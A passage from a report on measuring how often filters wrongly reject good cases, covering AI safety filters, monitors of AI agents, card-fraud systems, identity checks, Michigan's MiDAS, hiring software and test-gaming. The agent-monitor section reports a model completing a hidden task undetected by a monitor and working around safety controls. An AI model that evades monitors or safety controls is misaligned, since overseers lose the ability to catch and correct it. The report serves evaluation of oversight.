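A cautious model behind the filter can also hide the gap. With one model, the system refused 91 of the 100 harmful pictures, but none of those refusals came from the text filter. Pixtral answered such requests much more readily, and attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a filter, about as often with either text filter, and only 2% of the time with GuardReasoner-VL. An operator whose service accepts pictures, files or speech therefore needs both harmless and harmful probes in each form.

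### Monitors that watch AI agents

Filters also check the actions of AI agents, which run programs and change files with little human involvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes two kinds that the company uses internally: automated monitors that review the agents' actions afterwards and classifiers that can block them.

False-alarm rates for such monitors are harder to find than miss rates. In one of Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task undetected by a monitor based on Opus 4.8 in 22% of trials without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Without a false-alarm rate, these numbers don't show how good the monitor is.

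Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check the alerts. According to the system card, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined. If a monitor caught all of these cases but also flagged 0.1% of harmless outputs, more than 90% of its alerts would be false.

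## What is known from payment fraud and identity checks?

Payments pass through filters run by several companies, and none of them normally finds out that a payment it refused was genuine.

### Three filters for one payment

An online card payment typically meets these filters in turn:

1. The shop's own rules. A shop might block orders above $100, or hold orders of medium risk for an employee to check.
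2. The processor, which handles card payments for the shop. Stripe is one, and its fraud product, Radar, gives every payment a risk score and can block it.
3. The card issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card, which approves or declines the payment.

If the shop or the processor blocks a payment, the issuer never gets the chance to approve it. If the issuer declines it, the shop and the processor receive a code that often doesn't show whether the issuer suspected fraud, let alone whether it was right. Cardholders can dispute only payments that went through. In its guidance on letting some previously blocked payments through, Stripe warns merchants that they have "no way of knowing" which of those would have been fraudulent.

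The companies get some hints about whether a declined payment was genuine. A successful second attempt with another card suggests that the first was genuine, although thieves with several stolen card numbers also switch cards. Some issuers text the cardholder to ask whether they made the payment. A regular customer may complain to the shop. But what one company learns doesn't automatically reach the others.

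The errors also add up. If each of the three filters wrongly rejects 1% of the good payments it receives, about 3% of good payments will fail, but each company would measure only its own 1%. A shop that makes a real purchase at its own checkout tests all three filters at once.

### Stripe's randomised release

Manapat was already presenting Stripe's use of randomised release at a conference in 2015. In the simplest version, described in his 2018 talk, the company lets through 5% of the payments that its model would have blocked, chosen at random. He illustrates it with invented figures for a million payments, where the model blocks any score above 50:

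| | Score below 50, all allowed | Score above 50, released | Score above 50, estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20 payments, which gives the figures in the last column. The model's precision is therefore 80%, and it catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Its wrongful-rejection rate is 20,000 out of 910,000 legitimate payments, or 2.2%.

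In this example, 4,000 extra frauds get through on top of the 10,000 that the model misses anyway. Manapat suggests budgeting for the extra losses, as if the risk team allowed $10,000 a month for fraud it deliberately lets through.

Stripe could test any number of other thresholds and new models on the same released payments, whereas an ordinary trial that splits live traffic between two models compares only those two.

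It could also train better models. In Manapat's example, a company trains a model, uses it for a year and then trains a successor in the same way on newer data. The successor does much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the old model, which had changed the data by blocking payments, rather than to fraudsters adapting. According to the abstract of another Stripe talk, published by the data-science conference organiser PyData, a model trained only on allowed payments would have too few examples of fraud and would "forget" how to detect it. To prevent this, Stripe gives each released payment extra weight in training.

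The talk is good evidence that the method works at a large payment company, but it doesn't give Stripe's real release rate or results, so it provides no evidence of how many honest customers the company turns away. The method also yields no outcome when a later filter blocks a released payment, such as when the issuer declines it.

### How often do filters refuse genuine payments?

Stripe's system reaches the correct verdict on 99.9% of legitimate payments, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, which would mean it wrongly rejects 0.1% of them. The article puts online fraud at about one payment in 1,000. At those rates, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds and 999,000 legitimate payments, and the system would block about 999 of the legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

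The 99.9% figure is a vendor's claim about its own product, published second-hand, and it covers one of three filters. Firms that sell fraud filters also estimate how much merchants lose to "false declines". These estimates are at best a starting point for further research, because the sellers benefit from large numbers and because a customer whose card is declined may pay with another, so the shop loses nothing.

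A central bank or regulator could get a sounder figure by having issuers ask a random sample of cardholders whether they had attempted the payments the issuer declined. It would need to count frozen accounts separately, because a wrongful freeze is a single decision but can keep a customer from paying rent, receiving wages or buying food for weeks.

### Real people with real documents

Identity checks allow a much cleaner test, because a volunteer holding her own driving licence is certainly the person on it. Banks and government agencies increasingly check identity remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software decides whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person, and whether the two faces match.

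Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, worked with the US General Services Administration to test five commercial services. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people from across the country completed the test. They used their own phones, wherever they were, and tried all five services in random order without learning whether they had passed. The researchers gave the services animal names to hide the vendors' identities.

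| Service | Genuine people rejected | Range allowed for any one group | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black; darkest skin tones (both rejected more often) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

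Even the best service turned away one genuine person in ten. The ranges in the table show how far a group's rate could differ from the average before the researchers called the service inequitable. They are not the uncertainty in each overall rate, which is much smaller, at roughly one or two percentage points. The researchers set the ranges by repeatedly resampling the participants and recording the largest chance deviation in any group, which reduces false alarms from testing many groups at once.

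The ranges are wide, so a service could pass while treating groups quite differently. Marmot, for example, could have rejected 6% of one group and 15% of another and still counted as equitable. The group with the darkest skin tones had only 576 people, and three services came close to the upper limit for that group without exceeding it. The study is therefore stronger evidence of the problem at Dingo than evidence that the other services were fair.

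The rejection rates may be too low, because the results leave out people who gave up before finishing all five services, and those people were probably less comfortable with the technology. Some of the rejections may also have been correct. The researchers had not yet separated the causes, and one cause they listed was an expired licence, which a service may have good reason to refuse.

They also mixed in attempts they knew were fraudulent, so that vendors couldn't tune their services to accept everyone. The paper leaves out the results of those attempts, so its figures don't show whether Marmot has the lowest rejection rate because it is accurate or because it is lenient.

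### Which step turns people away?

The GSA study tested whole services. GSA planned to find out which step caused the most wrongful rejections and whether people with cheaper phones did worse. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) described the first results as preliminary, with a statistical analysis of every step to follow.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests the steps separately, at a facility in Maryland. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes its first round:

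| Step | Test | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Is the document genuine? | 12 systems, 1,000 real cards and 1,000 fakes | Detailed results not published |
| Do the faces match? | 16 systems, 1,633 paid volunteers | Under 1% for nine systems, but the worst matched nobody |
| Is the person live? | 21 systems, 660 people and over 1,200 attacks | Median 15% for active systems, none for passive ones |

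An active liveness check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only examines the image. The six active systems passed genuine people between 41% and 94% of the time. They failed 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. Two systems of each type stopped every attack, so the extra effort of active checks doesn't seem necessary for security.

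In the face-matching test, 55% of the errors occurred when the software tried to extract the face from the document, before it had compared anything. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports the same weakness in a second round in 2025, in which some systems failed to crop the photo. An operator who tested the matching software only on ready-cropped photos would miss these failures.

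The 2025 round also tested document checks, with poor results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that four of the seven systems rejected too many genuine cards to meet the department's minimum standard, and five accepted too many fakes. One system rejected 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine cards and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake card as a genuine one.

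Only one system met both standards. Microblink (2026) says that the system was its own and rejected 3.15% of genuine cards, against a limit of 10%. Microblink's webinar page, *Separating Signal from Noise*, describes more than 2,000 documents from 24 states, but Biometric Update mentions genuine cards only from Maryland and California.

Small errors at each step can add up to totals like those GSA found. Suppose a service combined a document check that wrongly rejects 3% of people, a face match that rejects 1%, and the median active liveness check, which rejects 15%. If the errors were independent, the service would turn away about 18% of genuine people. If a faultless passive liveness check replaced the active one, it would turn away about 4%. The real services may fail for other reasons, such as bad light in people's homes, but the comparison shows why an operator needs results for each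 step as well as for the whole.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to look for fraud among people who had received unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could issue a finding of fraud and start collecting the money without human involvement. In this report's terms, MiDAS was a filter and a finding of fraud was a rejection.

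The process, as set out in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, worked like this:

1. MiDAS looked for a mismatch between the wages that an employer had reported and the claimant's own account.
2. If it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often by posting it to an online account.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days (14 on paper), it recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if he chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if he also said that he hadn't meant to give false information.
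4. It demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If he didn't pay, the agency could seize his tax refunds and part of his wages.

One claimant, who said she had never seen the questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that an early state review found the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases examined. According to the final figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that also involved an investigator. It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

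Staff involvement may have helped, but the two sets of cases could have differed from the start. According to the court, staff who made decisions also used the same rules as the computer.

These reversals show low precision, about 15% for the findings made by computer, but they don't give a wrongful-rejection rate. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant did nothing wrong. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

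An earlier statement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributes more of the errors to the agency's arithmetic. In 72% of the 6,872 reversals it covers, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and treated the average as if the person had earned it every week. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed these fraud findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers didn't, so some real fraud may have gone unproven.

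Complaints didn't reveal the scale of the problem. Appeals settled only 4,955 (about 7%) of the fraud cases from the period, although people faced bills of thousands of dollars. Many learned of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. If so few people contest bills that large, an operator can't expect many to contest a rejected comment or a declined card.

### Would a few known-good claims have exposed MiDAS?

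Nobody is known to have tried this in Michigan, so the answer is a matter of analysis. Suppose the agency had created a few test claims with matching employer records:

| Test claim | Correct outcome | Likely result under MiDAS's rules |
|---|---|---|
| No work in the quarter, no wages reported | No fraud | No fraud |
| Six weeks' work at $1,300, then seven weeks without work, all reported truthfully; questionnaire unanswered | No fraud | Fraud |
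| Wages understated by mistake; claimant denies intent but ticks a triggering answer | Repayment without a fraud penalty | Fraud |

The wages in the second claim total $7,800. MiDAS would average them over the 13 weeks of the quarter, giving $600 a week, and would count that $600 as hidden income in each of the seven weeks for which the claimant truthfully reported nothing. Because the system applied fixed rules, one such claim would have exposed the error within weeks of the launch instead of nearly two years later.

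The first claim in the table, probably the one most people would think of first, would have passed. To think of the second, a tester would need to know that people lose jobs in the middle of a quarter and that some of them don't read old accounts. The second claim also has to go through the whole service, because a test that stopped once MiDAS had flagged the mismatch would have missed the step that treated a failure to reply as guilt.

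Choosing who would write down the correct outcomes would have been a harder problem. The agency controlled the decision rules, which treated silence as proof of intent. If the officials who wrote those rules had also written the answers, they might have entered "fraud" for the second claim, and MiDAS would have passed. Someone applying the law independently, such as an administrative judge, would have had to write the answers.

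A failed test might not have changed anything either. In the lawsuit, claimants alleged that officials knew many findings were invalid, and that the agency stopped some judges who had raised concerns from hearing fraud cases. They also alleged, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions*, that the agency's contingency fund had grown by about $152 million. If those allegations are true, the agency already had warnings. Known-good claims would very probably have exposed the faulty rules, but when an organisation gains from an error, someone outside it also needs to see the results.

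### Fictitious applicants

The US government submits test applications to its own systems, but usually to find wrongful approvals rather than wrongful rejections. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, invented 20 people and applied for subsidised health insurance in their names through the federal Marketplace. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) gives preliminary results.

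In October 2024, GAO applied for health insurance for four fictitious people, using social security numbers that the government had never issued. All four got cover, which cost the government about $2,350 a month. In one case, the Marketplace said it had verified the applicant's income from documents, although GAO had sent none. For 2025, the Marketplace initially approved 19 of the 20 applicants, and 18 still had cover in September. GAO abandoned one application because the broker stopped replying, and the Marketplace cancelled another applicant's cover because it had no proof of citizenship.

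GAO warns that these results don't generalise to all enrolments, but 18 successes out of 20 show that the controls have gaps. The investigators behaved as ordinary customers would, phoned when told to, and forged documents when asked for them, so they tested the website, the brokers and the call centre together.

The same technique can't easily measure wrongful rejection, because an invented person has no right to insurance and so is always a known-bad case for an identity check, however convincing his papers are. To test whether the Marketplace turns away people who qualify, GAO would need real volunteers, as in the identity study, or the cooperation of the agencies whose records the Marketplace consults.

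This matters when an agency responds to such findings by tightening its checks. GAO found that people had used one social security number to get cover under more than 125 policies in 2023. Officials told GAO that the Marketplace deliberately allows repeated use, so that the real owner of a number can still enrol after a thief has used it or someone has mistyped it. Blocking any number already in use would probably improve the results of GAO's next test and shut out some victims of identity theft. Tests with fictitious applicants would not reveal those wrongful rejections.

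## What is known from hiring?

Employers have to turn down most applicants, including many good ones. In 2024, employers using recruiting software from Workday, a large vendor, received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million job offers. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) takes these figures from plaintiffs suing Workday, who cite a Workday witness's testimony. With about 13 applications for every offer, even a perfect process would have turned down about 12 in 13.

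A payment filter can accept every good payment, but an employer with ten interview slots and 60 capable applicants must refuse 50 of them. Before submitting a known-good application, the employer therefore has to decide what the correct result would be. A qualified applicant should pass any rule that applies to each person separately, such as a required licence. In a ranking, the correct result depends on who else applied. If a strong CV comes 80th and the recruiter reads only the top 50, the rejection is wrong only if some of those 50 are weaker.

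### Where software turns applicants away

Software can stop an application at several stages, each with its own kind of error. The last column gives plausible examples:

| Stage | What the software does | Good applicant it might turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Knock-out question | Rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer about, say, a work permit or certificate | Someone with an equivalent foreign certificate |
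| Keyword or ranking filter | Rejects CVs that lack a term, or ranks them so low that nobody opens them | A developer who writes "Angular" where the rule expects "AngularJS" |
| Scored test or recorded interview | Scores the answers, and may reject people below a threshold | A fluent speaker whose accent the software transcribes badly |
| Language model reading the CV | Compares the whole CV with the job description | Someone who learned the work in an unusual career |

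A low ranking is the hardest of these to detect. Oregon State Ecampus' *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) points out that software has in effect rejected an applicant whose CV nobody opens, even though no rule disqualified him. An employer that counts only applications marked "rejected" will miss him, so it also has to record whether anyone opened each application.

### How often does software reject people on its own?

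Nobody has a reliable figure. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different answers, partly because they ask about different things.

At the low end, Enhancv, which sells CV services, questioned 25 American recruiters and found that only two (8%) had set their software to reject applicants because of what their CVs contained, for example when a match score fell below 75%. HR Gazette's *Resume Screening* reports that all 25 used knock-out questions, which Enhancv counted separately. Including those would raise the figure to 100%. If the 25 were a random sample, the true share of recruiters whose software rejects applicants over CV contents could be anywhere from about 1% to 26%.

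A larger survey by Resume Genius, another CV company, also found limited automation. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 19% of the hiring managers surveyed said AI screened out some candidates using rules set by people, and 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review.

At the high end, 65% of employers in MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* said that AI rejected candidates before any person reviewed them. This company sells CV services too. About 26% of employers said AI rejected up to a quarter of applicants, 25% said between a quarter and a half, 11% said between half and three-quarters, and 3% said more. If the remaining employers rejected nobody this way, the average employer's software rejected roughly 15% to 30% of applicants.

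Some survey questions are looser. HR Dive reports that 35% of companies using AI reject candidates on its recommendation at any stage, and another 39% do so only at the initial stages. A person may still read the application before acting on the recommendation. Wording can also change the answers a lot. Survale's *Into the Great AI Unknown We Go* reports that most employers in an annual benchmark had said they didn't screen with AI, but when the organisers asked in more detail, 39% of those in North America said they used it to screen, match or rank applications.

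Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a reason to distrust the low figures when it talked to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers with automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions". Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room*. The firm gives the example of a recruiter who never opens an applicant's video before the rejection goes out. A manager at such a company would probably tell a survey that people make the decisions. The employers had volunteered, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so the ICO's finding can't be turned into a percentage either.

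An employer can answer the question for its own process by counting the rejections that went out before anyone had opened the application.

### What employers believe about their filters

The best-known figures on wrongful rejection in hiring come from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a survey by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. It covered more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. More than 90% of the employers used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates. For highly skilled jobs, 88% agreed that their process screened out qualified people who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description, and 94% agreed for middle-skilled jobs.

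These percentages are shares of employers, not of applicants. An executive would agree with the statement whether they thought the process loses one good candidate in 1,000 or half of them. Most of the executives also couldn't have known the answer, because employers rarely learn how rejected candidates would have performed. In a 2026 survey, 47% of employers said AI may have filtered out qualified candidates, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them doesn't show that filters have improved since 2021.

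The Harvard survey is more useful as a guide to what to test. Fuller and colleagues describe systems that use a college degree as a stand-in for skill, or exclude anyone with a gap in full-time employment. An employer can check for such rules by submitting matched pairs of CVs, such as two that are identical except that one includes a year away from work to care for a parent.

### German answers in an English test

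In 2021, the journalist Hilke Schellmann and a colleague at *MIT Technology Review* tested two systems that score job interviews, MyInterview and Curious Thing. According to Gizmodo, they advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on both systems and chose the traits they wanted in a candidate. Schellmann then applied for the job.

Hilke Schellmann first took Curious Thing's interview normally, in English, and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then took it again, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and scored 6 out of 9 for English. She repeated the German interview and got another 6, according to the article's text as reproduced on downes.ca. MyInterview transcribed her German as meaningless English and still rated her a 73% match for the job, she recalls in Welcome to the Jungle's *Hilke Schellmann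 exposes the flaws in AI*.

These were known-answer tests with very few cases. The English and German interviews were a matched pair, with the same speaker and questions. The German interviews were known-bad cases, because nobody can demonstrate English by speaking German. One such result is enough to show that the English score partly reflects something other than English. The second German interview showed only that the first score wasn't a fluke.

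The test provides almost no evidence about wrongful rejections. Its one known-good case, the English interview, got a high score, and a single pass is compatible with a wrongful-rejection rate of up to 95%. But if nonsense can get a fairly good score, a good answer might also get a poor one for reasons unrelated to the job. Finding out would require testing competent applicants with many different voices and accents. Schellmann says her tests weren't comprehensive, and both products may have changed since.

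### Paired applications

Economists test employers more systematically by sending them CVs of equal quality under randomly assigned names that suggest the applicant's race or sex. If one group of names gets more replies than chance would explain, the names must be the cause.

In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 CVs in answer to about 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Employers responded to 9.65% of the CVs with names common among white Americans and 6.45% of those with names common among Black Americans. The method tests the whole hiring process, so it doesn't show whether a person or a program caused the gap.

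Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model far more cheaply and without taking up recruiters' time. For *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) attached names to more than 500 CVs and had three models rank them against more than 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. A comparison can be statistically significant even if the gap is small, so the 85.1% doesn't show how many applicants would lose an interview.

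The direction of the bias also varies. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against discrimination removed the gaps in an artificial test. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer should therefore test its own model with the prompt it uses, and test again when either changes.

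### Why a gap doesn't reveal the total

None of these experiments measures how many good applicants an employer rejects. In Boston and Chicago, CVs with Black-sounding names got about three fewer replies per 100 than CVs with white-sounding names, but more than 90 of every 100 CVs with white-sounding names also got no reply. Some of those employers missed a good applicant and others had better ones. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because nobody had established which employers should have replied to which CVs.

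Three invented filters show how little the gap reveals. Suppose equal numbers of good men and good women apply:

| Filter | Good men accepted | Good women accepted | Women's rate divided by men's | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 1.00 | 5% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 70% |
| C | 95% | 71% | 0.75 | 17% |

Filter B treats men and women identically but rejects 14 times as many good applicants as filter A. Filter C discriminates but rejects far fewer good applicants than B. An employer needs to measure both the gap between men and women and the total number of good applicants rejected, since neither can be worked out from the other.

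Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit each year. The required audit measures only the gap between groups' selection rates. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, this *impact ratio* is 0.8 for women. US federal agencies use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination, but the city doesn't require any particular result.

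The auditor counts all applicants, good and bad, so a tool that chose at random would get an impact ratio of about 1 in a large enough audit while rejecting good applicants as often as bad ones. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits and found that some auditors had used random numbers as the scores of imaginary applicants, so their results had no connection with the tool's decisions.

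When a tool gives scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. About half of all applicants are above it, whatever threshold the employer uses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, the ratio at the employer's threshold is 0.25.

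Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

The city's enforcement hasn't made up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit of that enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. City officials had found one problem in 32 bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. These calls were a kind of known-good probe, and they showed that a low number of complaints wasn't evidence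 that the tools worked well. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### What a large lawsuit can't establish

*Mobley v. Workday*, the case behind the figures on applications and offers, shows how hard it is to measure a filter's errors afterwards. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from companies using its software, alleging that its AI tools discriminate. Workday denies this and says that its customers control the decisions. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. The timing suggests that the rejection was automated, but it doesn't show which rule or score caused it.

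More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the broader class actions the plaintiffs want. The court will hear its arguments on 9 March 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of these people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An employer's switching on a feature doesn't prove that it scored applicants. In 2025, the judge allowed Workday to leave customers off a list of those using its AI features if it could show that they had never received scores, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). The data the plaintiffs obtained also don't include applicants' ages.

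Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison can't show whether the features made a difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so nearly everyone in it would report rejection or silence even if the features had doubled the rejection rate. A fair comparison would need all applicants to both groups of employers, including the successful ones.

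Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. She also found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) therefore advises companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. If companies follow that advice, the best evidence about hiring filters may stay private.

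### What past hires can't teach a filter

A company can build a CV filter by training a model on past applicants and selecting new ones who resemble those it hired. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) argue in *Hiring as Exploration* that such a filter uses only what the company already knows, so the company never learns about people it has seldom considered. Their alternative, as MIT Sloan explains, adds an "exploration bonus" for applicants whose quality is uncertain because of their education, work history or demographic group.

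Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 people with the usual background and hired 40 of them, or 10%. It has interviewed 20 with a rare background and hired one, or 5%. An ordinary filter would favor the usual background. But the 5% is much less certain, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points compared with 1.5 for the 10%. If the firm adds a bonus of two standard errors to each rate, the rare background scores 14.7% and the usual one 13%, so the firm interviews more people with the rare background. If it hires none of the next 60, their score falls to 3.7% and the extra interviews stop. If it hires ten of them, it has found a good source of applicants that the ordinary filter would have ignored.

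Li and colleagues tested the idea on records of recruiting for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They compared three models: an ordinary one, one that learned from new outcomes as they arrived, and one with the exploration bonus. The model with the bonus chose a more diverse group of people, who were also more likely to be hired than those the company had interviewed. The other two models also improved the hiring rate, but they selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

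This is good evidence that a filter trained on past hires can overlook promising people, but it doesn't show how many. The measure of quality was whether the company hired someone, not how well that person did the job, and the company's interviewers could overlook some of the same kinds of people as the old filter. The comparison also relies on estimates for applicants the company never interviewed.

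### Are current employees' CVs good probes?

The most obvious known-good applications are those of employees who do the job well. They are easy to get, and managers can vouch for the employees. But most of these employees, like a lender's past customers, have already passed the old filter, so a bad filter can accept all their CVs and still reject other good applicants.

Suppose 100 people could do a job equally well, and 40 of them have no degree. The employer's filter requires a degree, so it wrongly rejects 40% of these people. Everyone hired through the filter has a degree, so if the employer submits the CVs of 40 good employees hired this way, all 40 will pass. By the rule of three, that result seems to put the wrongful-rejection rate below 7.5%.

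If the vendor trained its model on data about the employer's workforce, the training data may include the CVs used in the test, and the test would then mainly measure memorization. The plaintiffs in the Workday case allege that the company trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. An employer planning this kind of test should ask its vendor which CVs were in the training data, and use only CVs that weren't.

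As with old loan applications, each CV must date from before the person was hired. Even then, the CV may not have deserved acceptance, because some good employees learned most of what they know after they arrived.

Employees' CVs can still reveal a wrong keyword, as the technical lead's own CV did, or a threshold that has been tightened. To find good people whom the old process always missed, the employer needs CVs from people who joined another way. It may have taken over a smaller company, made contractors permanent, or hired people on a colleague's recommendation without screening their applications. Some of them will now be doing well in jobs the filter would have rejected them for. With their permission, the employer can submit the CVs they had when they joined, then use matched pairs to find which rule rejects them.

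## How do probes get recognised and gamed?

A probe stops being useful once the filter, its staff or its vendor can identify it as a test, because they may then treat it differently from a real case. For example, an employee's CV makes a poor probe if the vendor trained its model on that CV, because the software may treat it differently from a stranger's. People sometimes arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

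### Allow-lists and tuning

An allow-list names senders or accounts that a filter lets through unchecked. Companies train their staff by sending them fake phishing emails, which the filter would normally stop. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how an administrator can use an allow-list in Microsoft's email service to deliver these messages unfiltered. Bypassing the filter does no harm here because the exercise tests the staff.

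An administrator might exempt the account that sends the company's hourly known-good emails from filtering, perhaps to stop annoying alarms. Those emails will then arrive even when the filter is wrongly quarantining customers' mail. The operator can check for this by sending a known-bad message from the same account. If that arrives too, the account is probably exempt.

Tuning a filter on the probes is harder to spot. If the filter rejects four probe orders for gifts sent to another address, its team might add an exception that fits only those four. The probes then pass, but the filter still rejects other people's gifts. This can also happen by accident if the hourly probes end up in the training data as good customers, because retraining then makes the filter accept those particular orders.

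Meta did something similar with scam advertisements, according to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Japanese regulators were using Meta's public, searchable ad library to judge how well the company dealt with scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo reported fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

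The staff then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". They also made each new search of the library trigger a fresh check of the ads it returned, so testing improved the result.

Meta told Reuters that this was not misleading, because it removed the ads from its platforms as well, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. Meta did remove the ads, but regulators' searches can show how common scams are only if Meta treats the ads they return like any others, and it was removing scams from those results first. The regulators were looking for ads that had been wrongly accepted, but a filter team could also give special treatment to the known-good cases used to find wrongful rejections.

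### Volkswagen's test detector

In the United States, Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emission controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The first affected cars were from model year 2009, and the agency didn't issue its first notice of violation until September 2015.

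The official test was easy to recognise because it took place in a laboratory. The software used cues such as the surrounding temperature and the position of the steering wheel, according to Popular Science's *EPA announces more testing to catch cheaters like Volkswagen*. The measurements could be accurate and still be a poor guide to how the car behaved on the road.

Probes sent to a filter have their own cues. They may come from accounts with no history, always arrive on the hour, or use the operator's office address.

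### Warnings and easy cases at airports

Undercover testers try to get fake bombs and weapons past the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) staff who screen passengers at American airports. These are known-bad cases, and when staff recognise a test, the results again look better than they should.

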